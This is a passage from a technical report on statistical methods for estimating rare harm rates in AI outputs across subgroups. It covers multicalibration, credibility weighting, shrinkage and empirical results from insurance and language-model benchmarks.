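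Plain calibration takes about ε⁻² samples, because predicting the estimated overall mean for every input is enough. Multicalibration over a fixed list of subgroups also takes about ε⁻² samples, because g subgroups divide the inputs into at most 2ᵍ non-overlapping parts, and the evaluator can estimate each part's rate separately. This helps less when there are many subgroups, since 20 overlapping subgroups can create about a million parts.

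The exponent of 3 comes from rounding predictions into bands. With K bands, rounding causes an error of about 1/K. With n samples, each band gets about n/K of them, so noise adds an error of about √(K/n). Keeping both errors near ε takes about 1/ε bands with 1/ε² samples in each, or ε⁻³ in total. To prove that no method can do better, the paper constructs a case with roughly 1/ε kinds of input whose rates rise in small steps, and a list of subgroups that forces the predictor to get the steps right.

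Lu and colleagues showed in November 2026 that calibrated multiaccuracy takes less data than multicalibration. The table compares the four conditions for g subgroups, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Condition | Samples needed | Order of magnitude for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1/ε² | ten thousand |
| Multiaccuracy | log(g)/ε² | tens of thousands |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | log(g)/ε² + 1/ε^2.5 | a hundred thousand |
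| Multicalibration | log(g)/ε² + 1/ε³ | a million |

Achieving the rate for calibrated multiaccuracy requires a randomized predictor, which can give identical inputs different predictions. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, point out that this randomness complicates auditing and reproducibility. They prove that a deterministic predictor can achieve full multicalibration at the ε⁻³ rate.

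These formulas can greatly overstate the number of labels needed for rare harms, because the bound has to cover every possible distribution of outcomes, including those in which harm is as likely as not. An evaluator who wants errors below 10 per 100,000 needs an ε of 0.0001, which makes ε⁻³ a trillion. But a yes/no label has a variance of 0.25 when the probability of harm is one half, and only 0.0002 when it is 20 per 100,000. At that lower rate, reducing a cell's standard error to 10 per 100,000 takes 0.0002/0.0001², or 20,000 labels, instead of 25 million.

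Predictions for rare harms also require fewer bands. If all predictions lie between 0 and 100 per 100,000, ten bands of width 10 cover them, while the full range from 0 to 1 would require 10,000. At 20,000 labels per cell, one subgroup's ten cells require 200,000 labels, and somewhat more if many inputs have above-average rates.

That is far less than a trillion, but it is still a lot of data for an error half as large as the average rate. In the earlier example of 200 subgroups, dividing each subgroup into ten bands would leave an average of 0.2 harmful outputs per cell, so most of the algorithm's corrections would fit noise.

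### Why always predicting zero can pass

Setting the tolerance is also difficult. The definitions so far use an additive tolerance, which limits the difference between the predicted and true rates. When harm is rare, a predictor can stay within this limit while providing no information about risk. Suppose the overall harm rate is 0.02%, the tolerance is 0.1%, and a predictor gives zero for every input. Because it predicts only one value, its error in each subgroup is that subgroup's harm rate. It therefore counts as multicalibrated unless some subgroup has a harm rate above 0.1%, five times the average.

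Weighting errors by subgroup size, as in the sample-complexity results, makes errors in small subgroups even harder to detect. The all-zero predictor's weighted error in a subgroup is the subgroup's harm rate times its share of traffic. If a subgroup with 1% of traffic produced all the harm, its harm rate would be 2%, a hundred times the average, but the predictor's weighted error there would be only 0.02%. The all-zero predictor would pass however the harm was distributed. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this by measuring each cell's error relative to the cell's own size. This requires a minimum subgroup size, and their guarantee needs more samples as that minimum gets smaller.

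Tolerances from other fields can be far too loose for rare harms. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* uses a tolerance of 0.01 and ignores groups below 0.1% of the sample. Those settings are reasonable for hospital admissions, but for a harm with a rate of 0.02%, a predictor that always outputs zero would pass even in a subgroup with fifty times the average rate. The paper's example prediction bands are 0.1 wide, so every prediction for a rare harm would fall in the lowest band. Each subgroup would then have a single cell, and multicalibration would reduce to multiaccuracy.

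One solution is a relative tolerance. La Cava, Lett and Wan (2023), in *Fair admission risk prediction with proportional multicalibration*, observed that a multicalibrated model can have larger percentage errors in groups with lower base rates, and that decision-makers might learn to distrust its predictions for those groups. Proportional multicalibration limits the percentage error in each cell:

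| E[Y | cell] − v | / E[Y | cell] ≤ α

The all-zero predictor has an error of 100% in every cell with any harm, so it fails at any useful tolerance. The requirement is therefore much better for rare harms, but it is hard to check. For a relative standard error of 10%, the evaluator needs 100 harmful outputs in every cell, not just in every subgroup. The observed percentage error is undefined in a cell with no harmful outputs.

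Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, compare the error with noise instead. They sort a subgroup's outputs by predicted rate and find the range of predictions over which the outcomes and predictions differ most in total. Dividing that difference by the subgroup's size, n, gives D. They then divide D by σ, the standard deviation that chance alone would give the subgroup's average error if every prediction were right:

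σ = √( Σ f(xᵢ)(1 − f(xᵢ)) ) / n

The metric takes the largest ratio over all subgroups and rescales it by the σ of the whole population. In the paper's experiments, leaving out the division by σ made the metric mostly noise. The all-zero predictor can't pass this test either, because its σ is zero and a single harmful output makes the ratio infinite.

For a rare harm, the noise in the count, σ times n, is about the square root of the expected number of harmful outputs. If a subgroup has 10,000 outputs, all predicted at 20 per 100,000, the expected number is two. Finding six gives an excess of four, or 2.8 times the noise. Among 200 such subgroups, at least one count that high is likely to occur by chance, even though it looks like strong evidence of an error. An evaluator should therefore compare the largest ratio of excess to noise with what chance would produce across that many subgroups.

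A low ratio, on the other hand, doesn't show that a small subgroup's prediction is right, because there may be too few labels to tell. An evaluator who reports the ratio should therefore also report how large the percentage error could be.

### Does correction help in practice?

Labels set aside to correct a predictor can't be used to train it, so correction is worthwhile only if it helps more than training on those labels would. Hansen and colleagues tested this in a study presented at the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets of tables, text and images, each with 10 to 20 overlapping subgroups. For simple neural networks on tabular data, the algorithms did not improve calibration in the worst subgroup over ordinary training. They could help large vision and language models, as well as models that were poorly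 calibrated to begin with. Ordinary calibration methods, which adjust predictions along the same curve for every subgroup, sometimes did nearly as well. The multicalibration algorithms were also sensitive to their settings and tended to work best with a lot of data.

Newer results are more favourable. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that Meta uses on hundreds of production models. The algorithm trains decision trees on the input's features and the current prediction, uses them to update the prediction, and repeats until results on held-out data stop improving. The trees find the groups of inputs where the predictions are poor, so nobody has to list the subgroups.

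To achieve multicalibration, the updates must use the current prediction as well as the input's features. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, prove that for this type of algorithm, updates based only on features are enough for multiaccuracy. If the updates can also target a band of predictions, the result is multicalibrated after a final rounding step.

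On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the worst subgroup's noise-scaled error by 56% on average, compared with 1.4% for the original algorithm. Its advantage was smaller when Tax and colleagues checked only a short list of subgroups fixed in advance, where the reductions were 54% for MCGrad, 36% for the original algorithm and 51% for a competing tree-based method.

In live tests at Meta, MCGrad beat a standard calibration method on 24 of 27 models. On another platform, it reduced overall calibration error for 86% of 120 production models. But error rose by at least 7.6% in the worst-affected tenth of those models, and by at least 26% in the worst-affected tenth of 65 models in a later round. Tax and colleagues examined some of the failures from the first round and attributed most to engineers' mistakes in setting up the data, such as training and testing on different populations.

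These results are impressive for common outcomes, but the public datasets provide little evidence about rare ones. The outcome occurred in 12% to 75% of cases, and even the smallest dataset had nearly 1,900 positive cases. The two million labelled outputs in the earlier example contained about 400 positive cases.

One of MCGrad's safeguards would also block most corrections for rare harms. By default, the algorithm creates a leaf, the group at the end of a tree's branch, only if the sum of f(x)(1 − f(x)) over the leaf's training examples is at least 20. For a rare harm, this sum is roughly the expected number of harmful outputs, so at a rate of 20 per 100,000 a leaf needs about 100,000 labelled outputs. Each of the 200 subgroups in the example has only 10,000, so none could have its own leaf. The safeguard keeps the trees from fitting noise, but it makes correction all or nothing, whereas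 a credibility factor would move a sparse cell's prediction partway toward the rate in its labels.

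## How are credibility weights built into multicalibration, and does the shrinkage survive?

Denuit and colleagues correct every cell instead of making all-or-nothing corrections, and use a credibility factor to set how much of each correction comes from the cell's own data. They also tried fitting a separate correction curve to each group of policyholders, but warn that when a group has little exposure, its curve has abrupt, irregular steps and predicts new claims poorly.

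### The algorithm

The algorithm starts from an existing premium, which here means the predicted number of claims per policy-year. Each policy belongs to exactly one group.

1. Sort the policies by their current premium and divide them into K bands. The policies from one group in one band form a cell.
2. Calculate each cell's residual, which is its observed claim rate minus its average premium. Do the same for each whole band.
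3. Give each cell a credibility factor based on its exposure w, and combine the two residuals:

z = w / (w + c)

correction = z × cell residual + (1 − z) × band residual

4. Add η times the correction to every premium in the cell, where the step size η is between 0 and 1.
5. Redraw the bands using the new premiums and repeat. Stop when η times the correction is at most a fraction δ of the average premium in every cell.

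The constant c plays the same role as k in the Bühlmann-Straub formula, but the reference value is different. A cell with almost no data gets the average correction for policies with similar premiums, so its premium isn't pulled toward the mean of the whole portfolio. If c is very large, every cell in a band gets the same correction, and the result is calibrated overall, which actuaries call autocalibration, but not within groups.

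Using the band makes sense because small groups often differ from the average. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (2026) applied the Bühlmann-Straub formula to ten years of commercial motor results from 96 American insurers. Pulling the estimates for small and mid-sized insurers toward the grand mean biased most of those estimates upward.

Denuit and colleagues call the link to credibility theory "algebraic rather than structural". In the Bühlmann-Straub model, each group has a fixed true rate, and the variance of those rates determines k. The multicalibration algorithm instead shrinks the current premium's error, which changes with every update, and c is a tuning parameter. The paper uses a variance formula to motivate the weight but doesn't assume a full probability model. The proof that credibility estimates have the least expected error therefore doesn't apply, and the actuary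 has to find a good value of c by other means.

### The motor insurance test

The case study splits 677,991 French motor policies into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The three groups are vehicles up to three years old, over three and up to nine, and over nine. Denuit and colleagues used ten bands, a step size of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.01. For comparison, they also fitted isotonic regressions, which are correction curves that never fall as the premium rises and use no credibility weights.

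In the results below, deviance measures how badly the premiums fit the claims in the test set, so lower is better. The Gini coefficient measures how well the premiums separate high risks from low ones, so higher is better.

| Premium | Deviance | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 36,311 | 0.578 |
| Autocalibrated, iterative | 33,883 | 0.724 |
| Autocalibrated, isotonic | 33,912 | 0.722 |
| Multicalibrated, iterative with credibility weights | 33,780 | 0.688 |
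| Multicalibrated, isotonic | 33,809 | 0.694 |

The multicalibrated premium with credibility weights had the lowest deviance, but about 96% of its improvement over the baseline came from autocalibration, which ignores the groups. Correcting by vehicle age lowered deviance by a further 0.3% but made the premiums worse at ranking risks.

The credibility weights may have contributed nothing. The iterative method beats isotonic regression by 29 points of deviance whether or not it corrects by group, and it uses the weights only when it corrects by group.

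Three large groups are also an easy test. The training set has about 407,000 policies for 30 cells, or an average of 13,600 per cell. If one policy in twenty had a claim, the average cell would have 680 claims, more than all the harmful outputs in the earlier example of 200 subgroups. With that much data, a cell's own residual is already reliable, so shrinkage changes it little. The paper doesn't report c, so readers can't work out how much shrinkage there was. Combining the same dataset's 22 regions and 11 vehicle brands would give up to 242 groups, many of them probably sparse. Comparing results on those groups with and without credibility weights would be a much better test of whether the method suits rare harms.

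### The same steps with harm labels

To use the algorithm on an AI system, an evaluator would replace policies with labelled outputs, claims with yes/no harm labels and the premium with a predicted harm rate.

Suppose one band contains outputs in three languages, all predicted at 30 per 100,000, and c is 10,000. The judge finds 33 harmful outputs among 101,000, a rate of 32.7, so the band residual is 2.7. The table shows the first update with η = 0.2. Rates, residuals and corrections are per 100,000.

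| Language | Labelled outputs | Harmful | Observed rate | Cell residual | z | Correction | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90,000 | 27 | 30 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 30.1 |
| Hindi | 10,000 | 5 | 50 | 20 | 0.50 | 11.3 | 32.3 |
| Swahili | 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 70 | 0.09 | 8.8 | 31.8 |

Swahili has by far the largest residual, but it rests on a single harmful output, so its correction is smaller than Hindi's.

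The insurance version needs two changes to work with harm labels. The first is to let c vary between bands. The earlier formula for k gives a c of about 1/(m × CV²), where m is now the band's rate and CV is the relative spread of true rates among the cells in that band. With a CV of 0.5, c is 80,000 for a band at 5 per 100,000 and 4,000 for a band at 100 per 100,000. A single c would give far too much weight to sparse cells in the low band or far too little to sparse cells in the high band.

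The second change is to multiply predictions instead of adding to them. Subtracting 3 per 100,000 from every prediction in a cell turns a prediction of 1 into a negative rate. A ratio avoids this. Once the band as a whole matches its labels, the evaluator can multiply a cell's predictions by

(harmful outputs found + 1/CV²) / (harmful outputs expected + 1/CV²)

For the Swahili cell, a c of 10,000 at the band's rate of 32.7 per 100,000 corresponds to a 1/CV² of about 3.3. The judge found one harmful output where 0.33 were expected, so the factor is about 1.19 and the estimate is 39 per 100,000. This is the ordinary credibility estimate, and the additive formula gives the same result if the evaluator applies it once with η = 1.

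### What happens when the update is repeated

The published algorithm repeats the update until the corrections are small. Denuit and colleagues say that each cell's residual is close to zero at convergence. They don't discuss how this affects the shrinkage, but the effect follows from their equations.

Suppose the bands stay fixed and the algorithm has converged completely, so every correction is zero. Then in each cell

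z × cell residual + (1 − z) × band residual = 0

Since (1 − z)/z = c/w, this means

cell residual = −(c/w) × band residual

Now multiply both sides by w and add up the L cells in the band. The left side becomes the band's total exposure W times the band residual, because the band residual is the exposure-weighted average of the cell residuals. The right side is −L × c × band residual. Therefore

(W + L × c) × band residual = 0

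The bracket is positive, so the band residual is zero, and therefore every cell residual is zero too. Each cell's average prediction then equals its observed rate for any value of c. With fixed bands, the updates converge to this point for any step size up to 1.

Repeated updates undo the shrinkage because each one starts from the previous, already shrunken prediction. If the credibility factor z is one half and η is 1, the first update closes about half the gap between the prediction and the observed rate. The second closes about half of what is left, and with further updates the gap approaches zero. The value of z affects only how quickly this happens.

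For the three languages above, with fixed bands and η = 0.2, the predictions per 100,000 change as follows.

| Updates | English | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 | 39 | 38 |
| 10 | 30 | 44 | 45 |
| 50 | 30 | 50 | 75 |
| 100 | 30 | 50 | 91 |
| Limit | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Credibility estimate | 30 | 41 | 39 |

After five updates, the predictions are close to the credibility estimates. After a hundred updates, the prediction for Swahili is 91 per 100,000, based on one harmful output.

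Redrawing the bands, as the published algorithm does, doesn't change the conclusion, because the same algebra applies to the final bands if the process settles. Redrawing can also remove the shrinkage sooner. If the Swahili predictions rise until they have a band to themselves, the band residual equals the cell residual, so the cell gets its full correction regardless of z.

Other multicalibration algorithms have similar end points. In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) study the kind of tree-based method that Meta uses. They prove that if every round fits its trees optimally, the predictor stops changing only once it is multicalibrated on the training labels. It then matches every cell's observed rate, including the noise, whereas credibility weighting deliberately leaves a gap between the prediction and the observed rate.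 The original definition of multicalibration concerns true rates, so a shrunken predictor can come closer to meeting it than one that fits the labels perfectly.

### How much shrinkage the stopping rule leaves

In practice the algorithm stops before it fully converges. Once the band residual is close to zero, the correction is about z times the cell residual. The rule then allows the algorithm to stop when, in every cell,

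|cell residual| / average prediction ≤ δ / (η × z)

With the published settings of δ = 0.01 and η = 0.2, a cell may keep a relative error of 50% if its z is 0.1 and about 6% if its z is 0.9. These figures also follow from the published equations, but the paper doesn't report them. The tolerance is looser for sparse cells, so some shrinkage survives.

The amount of shrinkage is arbitrary, though. In the three-language example, the algorithm would stop after about 35 updates with Swahili at 67 per 100,000, well above the credibility estimate of 39. The shrinkage also depends on η, which is supposed to control only the speed. Cutting η to 0.05 without changing δ would raise the permitted error at a z of 0.1 from 50% to 200%.

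The rule fails altogether for many cells with no harmful outputs. In such a cell the observed rate is zero, so the residual is always −100% of the prediction, and each update lowers the prediction by the same fraction, about η × z. If z is above 0.05 in every cell, that fraction never falls to 0.01, so the algorithm never stops and keeps lowering the prediction toward zero, the estimate that credibility weighting was supposed to prevent. This problem would be unlikely in the motor test, where a typical cell has thousands of policies, but with rare harms most cells could have no harmful outputs.

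### Designs that keep the shrinkage

The simplest remedy is to correct once and stop. When the groups don't overlap, this loses little, because Denuit and colleagues prove that replacing each premium with the true average outcome for its premium level and group achieves multicalibration in one step. An evaluator can fix the bands using the original predictions, set η to 1, apply the credibility-weighted correction and publish the result.

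Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, tested a one-pass correction on a related problem. A model at the travel site Booking.com predicted how much a free benefit would increase each user's chance of booking, but its average predictions were wrong for some countries. Before subtracting each country's estimated error, the researchers multiplied it by b²/(b² + σ²), where b is the true error and σ² is the variance of the estimate. The data came from an experiment with 18.5 million user sessions in each arm, and they included only countries with at least 10,000 observations. Subtracting the full estimated error made the most extreme negative error worse by nearly one standard deviation. The shrunken correction avoided this and agreed most closely with held-out results.

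This supports shrinking a single correction, but Persson and colleagues' way of estimating the weight would be unsafe for rare harms. They estimate σ² for each group by resampling its own data. If a subgroup's data contain no harmful outputs, neither will any resample, so the estimated noise will be close to zero and the weight close to 1. The subgroup's predicted rate would then be corrected almost all the way to zero. An evaluator should instead base the noise estimate on the predicted rate or the band's rate. Persson and colleagues also warn against checking the corrected predictions on the data used to compute the correction, because the remaining error will look too small.

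Another design calculates the shrunken estimates once and uses them as fixed targets. The algorithm can then run indefinitely, because it converges to these targets rather than to the observed rates. One way to set the targets is to add c artificial outputs to each cell at the band's harm rate. For Swahili, this adds 10,000 artificial outputs, 3.3 of them harmful, and brings the target to 39 per 100,000.

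Fixed targets are useful when the predictor has to satisfy several requirements at once, but they may be inconsistent. In the example, the three targets average 31.4 per 100,000 when weighted by exposure, while the band's observed rate is 32.7. Scaling all three up by about 4% removes the gap. The same problem arises across sets of subgroups, since the targets for languages and the targets for topics must imply the same overall rate.

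The third option is to repeat the update but stop when predictions on held-out data get worse, as Tax and colleagues' algorithm does. It then refits on all the data using the best number of rounds. If the first round makes those predictions worse, the algorithm keeps the original predictor.

There is good evidence that stopping early helps. Haimovich and colleagues ran 20 rounds on five datasets. The standard version of the method reached its lowest held-out multicalibration error within two rounds on the three datasets with at most 2,000 rows, and after about six on the two with more than 20,000. The error then rose by up to about a third on the smaller datasets. In simulations for *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), Ye and Li found that the best stopping point, measured as the step size times the number of updates, was almost the same for different step sizes. It came later when there was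 more data. Choosing it by cross-validation, which rotates the held-out portion, worked well throughout.

The three-language example fits this pattern, since its five updates of 0.2 add up to a step of 1 and produce nearly the same estimates as credibility weighting. But one stopping point can't suit every cell. In a cell with a z of 0.9, those five updates would close only about 63% of a real gap, while credibility weighting would close 90%.

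Rare harms also make the stopping point hard to find. If an evaluator with 200 subgroups and two million labels held out a fifth of the labels, the held-out set would contain about 80 harmful outputs, an average of 0.4 per subgroup. That may be enough to detect when the predictor as a whole has begun to fit noise, but not to tell whether the correction for one small subgroup has gone too far. Held-out stopping therefore works better as a check on the other designs than as the only source of shrinkage.

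### Subgroups that overlap

The obvious ways of extending Denuit and colleagues' algorithm to overlapping subgroups don't work well.

If an evaluator split overlapping subgroups into combinations that don't overlap, almost every z would be near zero, and the evaluator would learn little about any language as a whole. Twenty languages and thirty topics make 600 combinations, and dividing each into ten bands makes 6,000 cells. Two million labelled outputs would give an average of 333 per cell. At a harm rate of 20 per 100,000, an average of 0.07 outputs per cell would be harmful.

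The alternative is to correct for languages and topics separately, but then the same harmful output can count twice. In an extreme case, two subgroups contain almost the same inputs, such as Swahili speakers and users in Tanzania. Suppose their observed rate is 80 per 100,000 above the prediction and z is one half for each. The correction for each subgroup is then 40. Adding both corrections gives 80, which leaves no shrinkage. Applying them in turn gives 40 and then half of the remaining 40, for a total of 60.

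Crossed random effects avoid the double counting. This is a regression in which each input's rate depends on an effect for every subgroup it belongs to:

log(harm rate) = log(original prediction) + language effect + topic effect + user-type effect

The model estimates all the effects together. The software estimates a separate variance for each family of effects from the data, and the fitting procedure penalises large effects by an amount that depends on that variance. In the extreme case above, an additive version of the model gives a total correction of 53, because the two effects each have the same variance as the noise. Their sum therefore has twice the noise variance and a credibility factor of two thirds.

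A random-effects model keeps its shrinkage even when the software runs to full convergence, because the penalty is part of what the fitting minimises. In the insurance algorithm, z changes the size of each step but not where the steps end.

Subgroup effects alone make a predictor roughly multiaccurate, not multicalibrated. To correct errors that vary with the predicted rate, the evaluator can add an effect for each combination of subgroup and band, and give these effects their own variance. Effects for overlapping subgroups, such as medical questions in Hindi, can be added the same way. If the data give little evidence that these combinations matter, their estimated variance will be small and the model will shrink their effects almost to zero. With few harmful outputs, though, that variance is as hard to estimate as k. The method is also less transparent, because no subgroup has a single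 z that a reader could check by hand.

One credibility-weighted pass is enough for a few non-overlapping subgroups, and it is easy to audit. AI evaluators usually care about overlapping subgroups, though, and crossed random effects are the better choice for those.

### Has anyone tried this on AI outputs?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published application of credibility-weighted multicalibration to AI outputs. In the closest work, *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) used multicalibration without credibility weights to predict whether individual answers from the model Qwen3-8B were correct. Some of their overlapping subgroups were based on question topic, and others on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or seriously considered more than one answer.

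Grouping answers by reasoning revealed errors that were not visible when they were grouped by topic. For one set of computer-security questions, a predictor already corrected by topic gave an average confidence of 76%, and 75% of the answers were right. But where the model had considered several plausible answers, only 50% were right, compared with 91% of the rest. Adding the reasoning subgroups reduced the mean squared error of the predictions by 4.5% to 15% on four question-answering benchmarks. It also reduced the error when Fedorova and colleagues predicted unsafe responses instead of wrong answers.

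Each correction in their main method moves a cell to its observed rate, however few answers the cell contains. This matters less when the outcome is common, and Qwen3-8B got 17% to 79% of answers wrong, depending on the benchmark. At a 17% error rate, a cell of 50 answers would contain eight or nine mistakes on average. At 20 harmful outputs per 100,000, the same cell would contain 0.01 on average, so its observed rate would almost always be zero.

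## How well has shrinkage worked on AI evaluations so far?

Researchers have been testing shrinkage on AI evaluations since at least 2024, with mostly good results. But they have tested it on outcomes such as wrong answers and satisfaction ratings, which are far more common than serious harms.

Kawano and colleagues published the most detailed test in September 2026. They treat the outputs under evaluation as a fixed population, like the residents of a country, and the labelled outputs as a survey of it. A survey large enough for a national figure may reach only a few people in each district. Statisticians call the methods for this problem small area estimation.

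### From direct to smoothed estimates

Shrinkage starts from the direct estimate, which is the average of a subgroup's own labels. If some outputs were more likely to be sampled than others, weights correct for the difference.

Prediction-powered inference adds a cheap prediction for every output, such as a score from a model judge, while people label only a random sample. The estimate is

average score over all outputs + average of (label − score) over the labelled outputs

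Suppose the model judge's scores average 0.70 over a whole subgroup. In the labelled sample, its scores average 0.76 and the human labels average 0.80. The judge's scores were therefore 0.04 too low on the sample, and adding 0.04 to 0.70 gives an estimate of 0.74. The direct estimate of 0.80 was probably too high, because the sample happened to contain higher-scoring outputs than usual.

Random sampling keeps this estimate unbiased even if the model judge is poor, but poor scores add noise. To reduce this noise, a refinement multiplies the adjustment by a slope, λ. The estimate does not use the scores at λ = 0 and equals the formula above at λ = 1. Kawano and colleagues fit a single slope to the labels from all subgroups.

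Kawano and colleagues then smooth the prediction-powered estimates with a model that Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published in 1979 for estimating incomes in small places. The model is a credibility-weighted average that uses each estimate's own sampling variance as the noise term. The reference value comes from a regression, so it can differ between subgroups, for example according to their average judge scores.

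The last version also uses a taxonomy that places each subgroup in a broader category. It pulls a subgroup's estimate toward those of other subgroups in the same category, much as hierarchical credibility pulls a car model's rate toward its brand's.

### Thirty-four task types

The first test used public records of how language models had answered 9,324 benchmark questions. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 task types from five benchmarks. They drew a random sample of 10% of the questions, or about 27 per task type, and repeated this 100 times. Because the records include phi-4's result on every question, the researchers could measure each method's error exactly.

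They tried three predictors, all based on earlier models: the answers of a specialist mathematics model, the answers of a small general model, and historical difficulty (the share of about 2,200 earlier models that got the question right). The table shows the root mean squared error in percentage points as they added one component at a time.

| Components so far | Maths specialist | General model | Historical difficulty |
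|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| + pull toward the overall mean | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| + prediction-powered input | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| + predictor's subgroup average in the reference value | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| + taxonomy | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

Doubling the number of labels lowered the direct estimate's error to 5.6 points, and the full method with historical difficulty did almost as well. Nearly nine tenths of the full method's improvement came from the predictor. The taxonomy mattered most with the maths specialist, which did well on mathematics but poorly on following instructions. Its errors were similar within each benchmark, so the taxonomy could correct for them.

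Pulling estimates toward the overall mean hardly helped, reducing the error only from 8.19 to 8.04 points. Under the credibility formula, the best weighted average has an expected squared error Z times that of the direct estimate, so this reduction corresponds to a Z of about 0.96. This means the task types differed too much for their overall mean to be of much use. Rare harms are different because noise dominates. In the earlier example, weighting cut the typical error by more than half but was barely more accurate than using the overall mean alone.

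A weak predictor can make estimates worse. With λ fixed at 1, the two single-model predictors raised the error from 8.2 to about 10.5 points. The fitted slope was only about a third, which kept the error close to that of the direct estimate.

### Sixty-three kinds of conversation

The second test used PRISM, the dataset in which users rated every response themselves, on a scale from 1 to 100. Its 68,371 responses fall into 63 subgroups, one for each combination of 21 language models and three conversation types. A 10% sample provides about 108 ratings per subgroup. The predictor was a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, which read each conversation and guessed the user's rating. Scoring the whole dataset cost about six dollars.

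The direct estimate had a root mean squared error of 2.5 points. Smoothing with the model judge's scores reduced the error to 2.3 points, and adding the taxonomy reduced it to 1.9. The best version, with an error of 1.5 points, left out the taxonomy but added three facts about each response: its length, whether it answered the opening prompt, and whether the user had preferred it to the alternatives. In one sample that Kawano and colleagues examined closely, 95% intervals in the sparsest quarter of subgroups averaged 15 points wide for the direct estimate and 7 for this version. Over 100 samples, this version's intervals contained the true value 94.3% of the time.

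The record of users' preferences probably helped a lot. Users rated the responses they preferred 82 on average and the others 54, while the model judge's scores for the two groups differed by only about 5 points. Most chatbots show one response at a time, so their developers don't have this record for most traffic and should expect a smaller improvement.

### Choosing an estimator without knowing the truth

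The taxonomy helped on the benchmark but made the best PRISM estimator worse, so an evaluator needs a way to choose among estimators. Kawano and colleagues randomly split each subgroup's labelled outputs into five parts, fit every candidate estimator to four of them, and compare its estimate with the direct estimate from the fifth. They repeat this, holding out each part in turn, and average the squared differences.

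This simple score has two biases. First, the held-out estimate is noisy, which makes every candidate look worse than it is. Second, all five parts come from the same sample, so if that sample happens to contain unusually good responses, a method that follows the labels closely will match the held-out part even though both are too high. If d is the direct estimate's sampling variance, this second bias makes the direct estimate's score too low by d and the score of a method that ignores the labels too high by d. The corrected score removes both biases by estimating how closely each candidate follows the direct estimate.

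On PRISM, the correction made no real difference to the choice of method. With or without it, the chosen methods had an average error of about 1.5 points. But the uncorrected score overstated the chosen method's error fourfold, while the corrected score overstated it by only 7%. An evaluator who plans to publish the error alongside the rates therefore needs the correction. A single score can still be quite inaccurate. In the sample that Kawano and colleagues examined closely, the winning method scored 1.09, but its average error over 100 samples was 1.53.

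### Earlier tests

In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) studied a model that predicted whether diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 admissions from about 74,000 and divided each sample into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients. Their method is a regression with a term for each attribute and each combination of attributes, plus a penalty that shrinks terms the data don't support.

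One study compared structured regression with older shrinkage methods, including an empirical Bayes estimator that uses the same formulas as Bühlmann and Straub's, even for the between-group variance. The study therefore tested actuarial credibility on an AI system, under another name. The empirical Bayes estimator performed about as well as the structured regression, and both were much more accurate than direct estimates in small subgroups. The regression also gave confidence intervals up to 20% narrower, with coverage close to the stated level.

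Herlihy and colleagues' second dataset contains 4,282 audio clips for testing speech recognition, from only 105 speakers. When they treated the clips as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender interacted in the error rates. That evidence disappeared when they averaged each speaker's clips first. An evaluator with many rewordings of a few jailbreaks could make the same mistake by treating each rewording as independent.

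In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested empirical Bayes on four language models and more than a dozen datasets, with samples as small as ten questions per topic. They shrank each topic's direct estimate toward a regression prediction based on the topic's text, the model's confidence and which model was answering. On the multiple-choice datasets, empirical Bayes had a mean squared error that was on average 30% lower than that of direct estimates and 20% lower than that of the regression alone. Its intervals were about 20% narrower, but their coverage was sometimes closer to 90% than the intended 95%.

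Shrinkage did not always help. On the text-generation tasks in BIG-bench, a large benchmark collection, most topics had plenty of questions and the regression predicted badly. Empirical Bayes had a mean squared error 60% higher than the direct estimates, though the error was small in absolute terms. In theory, the weight should have protected against this, but the evaluator has to estimate the weight, and that estimate can be wrong.

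*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) added data from outside the evaluation. When several customers use the same AI model, each can share its subgroup averages and counts without sharing the underlying records. SureMap uses them to set a reference value for each subgroup, then shrinks each customer's estimates toward those values. In one test, the "customers" were 49 American states and Puerto Rico, all using an income classifier trained on Californian data. The typical error was about half that of direct estimates, and estimates improved for 48 of the 50. In a speech-recognition test with 20 artificial customers, errors fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5. With data from even one other customer, SureMap did better than the methods that used a single customer's data.

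SureMap's model adds up the effects of each attribute and of their combinations, like the crossed random effects recommended earlier for overlapping subgroups. On the state data, most of the benefit came from an overall effect and the effects of single attributes, and effects for pairs of attributes added nothing. If harm rates behave similarly, an evaluator could learn much about medical questions in Hindi from the separate effects of topic and language.

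### What to shrink toward

The benchmark test compared four reference values using the same direct estimates. Shrinking toward the overall mean gave an error of 8.0 points, compared with 7.8 for the parent benchmark, 7.2 for the general model's accuracy on each task type, and 6.7 for historical difficulty. The overall mean is therefore best kept for cases where nothing is known about how the subgroups differ.

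Evaluators should choose a predictor by how well its subgroup averages track the true rates, which can differ from how well it predicts individual outputs. The two single-model predictors had almost the same correlation with phi-4's individual results, 0.31 and 0.33, but the general model predicted much better which task types were hard. On PRISM, the model judge's correlation with users' ratings was 0.40 for single responses and 0.93 for subgroup averages.

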